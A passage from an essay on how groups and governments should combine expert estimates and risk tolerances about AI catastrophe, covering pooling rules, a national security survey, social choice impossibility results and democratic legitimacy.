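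Something similar can happen with AI. If two experts both started at 1% and reached 10% through separate discoveries, their combined evidence supports 55%. Both would reject a policy worth adopting only if the risk exceeds 20%, but anyone who knew about both discoveries should adopt it. Mongin notes that the conflict in the urn example disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and update. So the unanimity argument for the mean is strongest after a group's members have shared their evidence, when the main reason for multiplying that evidence no longer applies.

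### How much risk would people accept?

The retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, tell a story about the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942 he had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. To decide, he needed a tolerance, the highest probability of disaster he would accept in exchange for the benefits.

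Tolerances and action thresholds are related but different. Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad for a country as leading the world in AI would be good. The country should then tolerate a risk of up to 1%. If giving up its lead would remove the whole risk, 1% would also be the threshold for doing so. But if other countries would carry on, and giving up the lead would remove only a fifth of the risk, the threshold would be 5%. A government that put the risk at 3% could then consider it intolerably high and still be right not to act alone.

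The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 US national security professionals, most of them current or former government employees, about the probability of an AI catastrophe and their tolerance for that risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers. Asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 40% of respondents put the probability at 5% or more, according to the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

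It also asked how high a risk of catastrophe a society should tolerate to gain the wealth and strategic advantages of leading in AI. Among respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, and nearly half of this last group set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% were too uncertain to give a limit.

Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. But the respondents chose ranges, not exact numbers, and the 61% includes people whose two answers fell in the same range:

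| Risk compared with the person's own limit | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both the risk and their limit might think the risk is 4% and accept 2%, or the other way round. So the share who think the risk is above their limit could be anywhere from 45% to 61%, and whether they are a majority depends on about nine people who chose the same range for both. In their foreword to the report, Shanahan and Reiner write that a majority of respondents put the risk at or above their limit, but the 34 people who did so are only 31% of the full sample.

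The institute also recruited people through professional networks and their contacts, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that this may have attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. The results therefore don't show what national security professionals in general think. They also don't show which policies the respondents would support, because the tolerance question didn't cover how much any policy would reduce the risk.

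The survey was still right to ask the same people both questions. To see why, suppose a group has three members:

| | Probability of catastrophe | Tolerance | Verdict on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6% | 5% | too high |
| Bashir | 2% | 1% | too high |
| Chloe | 1% | 20% | acceptable |
| Mean | 3% | 8.7% | acceptable |
| Median | 2% | 5% | acceptable |

Two of the three think the risk is too high, but the mean probability is below the mean tolerance, and the same is true of the medians. Geometric pooling doesn't help, since it gives a probability of 2.3% and a tolerance of 4.9%. Chloe's unusually high tolerance explains the result for the means. The medians are misleading because they compare Bashir's probability with Alice's tolerance. If a survey published only the averages for each question, nobody could tell that most of this group thinks the risk is too high.

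The opposite can also happen. If each member's probability and tolerance were swapped, only Chloe would think the risk was too high, but the group's average probability would exceed its average tolerance.

### When people want the same policy for opposite reasons

When people's values differ as well as their beliefs, a group could average both and choose the option with the highest expected value. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show that this can go against everyone's wishes. In their example, two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, dying at −5 and not fighting at 0. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting, so both want to fight. But averaging their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning, and averaging their values gives −2 for either result, so a group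 that acted on the averages would call off the duel.

This pattern could easily arise in AI policy. A campaigner who wants slower AI progress might support a licensing law because she expects it to hold companies back. An investor who wants faster progress might support the same law because he expects it to reassure customers and increase sales. They agree on the law, but at least one of them is wrong about what it will do.

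The conflict doesn't depend on using simple averages. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered every procedure that meets the following conditions:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
2. If everyone has the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
3. The group maximises expected value.
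4. The group never chooses an option if some other option is better for everyone by their own lights.

They proved that the only such procedures take the group's beliefs from a single member, the dictator.

In 1995, Mongin proved a related result for a group that must choose consistently under uncertainty, as its members do. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, and the group must respect every unanimous strict preference, then it must take either its beliefs or its values from a single person. If it must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent, no procedure can meet all the requirements. Economists call the two requirements about members' preferences Pareto conditions.

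Mongin replies, in the paper with the urn, that groups shouldn't always respect unanimous preferences. He calls agreement like the duellists' "spurious unanimity". In his view, a preference isn't itself a reason for a group to act, so the group has to look at the reasons behind it. If those reasons contradict each other, they don't make a case for or against the policy, so showing that support for a licensing law is spurious wouldn't show that the law is bad.

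This seems right when a group is trying to work out what to do. If the campaigner and the investor told an adviser their reasons, the adviser should investigate what the law would do before counting their agreement in its favour.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group must follow its members' unanimous preference only when they all agree on the probabilities of the possible results. They prove that, under this weaker condition, the group's beliefs must be a linear combination of its members' beliefs, and likewise for its values, so averaging both is reasonable.

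In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) objects that even this condition makes the group respect some spurious agreement. The two experts who both put the total risk at 10% agree on that number only because their disagreements about misuse and loss of control cancel out. Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimity only when everyone agrees about the probability of everything. He also requires it to revise its preferences by Bayes' theorem when everyone learns the same thing. If the group's preferences must also change smoothly with its members' preferences, it has to average values linearly but beliefs geometrically. The theorem doesn't apply if the only possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

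Dietrich's version of the duel shows why updating matters. A group that averages its members' beliefs linearly learns that one man doesn't have a better weapon. Its earlier probabilities imply that it should now prefer fighting, but it still prefers not to fight. An AI panel with the same problem might adopt a plan for what to do after a bad safety test, then reject the plan when the bad result arrives.

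But the two experts' agreement on 10% doesn't seem spurious enough to ignore. If a policy reduces both risks equally, it makes no difference which expert is right about the route, so it would be strange to reject the policy because they disagree about that. The mean is better for this decision, while geometric pooling is better for a panel that needs to keep to its plans as evidence arrives.

Elkin and Pettigrew describe another difficulty with averaging beliefs and values separately. Suppose the campaigner and the investor rate "the law passes" and "the law fails". Both prefer it to pass, so the group does too. But if they instead rate "the law passes and slows AI" and "the law passes and speeds it up" separately, the averages may favour rejecting it. Matthias Hild showed in 2001 that a group's preference can switch back and forth as the descriptions become more detailed. In theory, the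 group could avoid this by describing everything anyone cares about, but that isn't feasible for a real policy.

### Vote on the policy, vote on the tolerance, or use a range

A group could organise its decision in at least three ways. It could vote directly on the policy. It could pool its members' probabilities and vote only on how much risk to tolerate. Or it could keep the whole range of probabilities and look for a policy that does well across it. For Alice, Bashir and Chloe, who only have to decide whether the risk is too high, the results are:

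| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Vote on whether the risk is too high | too high, 2 to 1 |
| Pool the probabilities at 3% and vote on the tolerance | acceptable, 2 to 1 |
| Compare the range from 1% to 6% with the median tolerance, 5% | no verdict, or too high under a more cautious rule |

**Voting on the policy** lets each person combine their own probability, tolerance and view of what the policy would do. It avoids comparing Bashir's probability with Alice's tolerance, and it can't adopt a policy that everyone opposes. But it treats factual mistakes the same way as differences in values. If Alice has misread a test result and the risk is really 3%, her vote is wrong by her own standards, since she would accept a risk of up to 5%.

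**Pooling the probability and voting on the tolerance** corrects this kind of mistake. Alice now compares 3% with her limit of 5% and changes sides, so the group accepts the risk. But if Alice was the only one who understood the test result, pooling has replaced her good estimate with a worse one. The pooling rule also matters more here than in a vote on the policy, because switching from the mean to the geometric pool can change everyone's estimate at once.

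Under this arrangement, experts estimate the risk and citizens or their representatives decide how much to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments have yet to agree on the right risk tolerances for AI and that the decision calls for democratic deliberation. Expertise in AI doesn't give researchers special authority to decide how much danger other people should face. Setting the tolerance before publishing the estimate would help prevent people from choosing a tolerance to justify the policy they want.

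A group that votes separately on each part of a question can reach a conclusion that every member rejects, and the danger grows with the number of parts. The six experts, for example, each reject a different step of an argument but accept its conclusion as a group. Similarly, a group that voted separately on whether the AI risk is high, whether licensing would reduce it and whether the cost is acceptable could adopt licensing even though every member opposed it. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes the same conflict among three judges. Each judge would deny damages because he or she rejects one of the three claims that the plaintiff must prove, but each rejects a different claim, so two of the three judges accept each claim.

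In this example the judges could avoid the conflict by requiring more than two-thirds support for each claim. Nehring proves that for many more complicated decisions, the only way to avoid it while judging the claims separately is to let one person decide. He argues that unanimous verdicts should prevail when people are deciding about their own interests, but that the case for this is weak when they share responsibility for a judgment, as judges do. An expert panel that advises a government is more like a court, while there is a stronger case that a unanimous verdict should prevail when citizens are deciding how much danger to live with.

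**Deciding from a range** avoids having to choose a pooling rule. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss two ways of doing it:

- Under Maximality, a group prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Otherwise, the rule doesn't choose between them.
- Under Γ-Maximin (gamma-maximin), the group compares the worst expected value that each option has anywhere in the range, and picks the option whose worst is best.

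The five panel members' estimates range from 0.1% to 60%. Under Maximality, the panel can't choose between licensing and doing nothing, because licensing is worthwhile at 60% but not at 0.1%. It can't choose between safety tests and doing nothing either, since tests are only worthwhile above 0.5%. Under Γ-Maximin, only the 60% estimate matters. The expected loss at 60% is 60 without any policy, 49 with licensing and 38 with a long pause, so the panel would choose the pause from these three options. A single member with a very high or very low estimate can thus block a decision under Maximality, while the most worried member determines the choice under Γ-Maximin.

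Neither rule overrules a unanimous preference when the members share the same values, and this guarantee is also the mean's main advantage. Both rules can overrule one when values differ.

A narrower range is more useful. In LEAP, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it's rapid. With the invented costs above, safety tests are worth it at both ends of this range, while a long pause isn't worth it at either end. Only the case for licensing depends on where in the range the risk lies, so a government could introduce the tests immediately and focus on learning more about licensing. It would still have to decide whose estimates to leave out of the range, and people who put the risk at 0.1% or 60% could reasonably object to being excluded.

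### Why vote if voting isn't more accurate?

The people who bear a risk have a claim to an equal say in whether to take it, even if someone else could make a better decision for them. Unlike Condorcet's argument, this one doesn't require voters to be right more than half the time. Dietrich and List make a similar distinction for probabilities. If a group's opinion is supposed to represent its members fairly, there is a case for weighting them equally, but if it's supposed to be correct, the more competent members should count for more.

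Equality is a better argument for giving everyone an equal vote on how much risk to tolerate than on how likely a catastrophe is. If Chloe accepts a 20% risk because she greatly values the medicines AI might produce, Alice and Bashir can disagree with her values, but they can't claim to know better. But if she puts the risk at 1% because she hasn't read the evidence, she isn't entitled to have the group take that estimate seriously.

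Voting also shows who is responsible for a policy. Nobody on the panel of five believes the risk is 17.4%, so if a policy based on that number fails, every member can say it wasn't their estimate. A legislator who votes for a pause has to defend that vote, and the public can remove legislators whose defence it rejects. This works only if the votes are public, which conflicts with using secret ballots to keep people from influencing each other.

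Spurious unanimity doesn't defeat this argument. Mongin separates the Pareto condition from the principle of democratic sovereignty. Under that principle, political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people, whose representatives must answer to them. A president who wins every vote is legitimately elected even if some voters preferred another candidate and voted strategically. Similarly, a legislature could legitimately pass a licensing law that both the campaigner and the investor support, but the vote would be poor evidence that the law will work.

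A national vote on AI risk would be less equal than it looks, because most of the people at risk couldn't take part. If a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, most of the dead would be from outside the country that accepted the risk, yet that country would get a large share of the benefits. Its legislators could count foreign deaths in L, but foreigners couldn't vote them out for ignoring those deaths.
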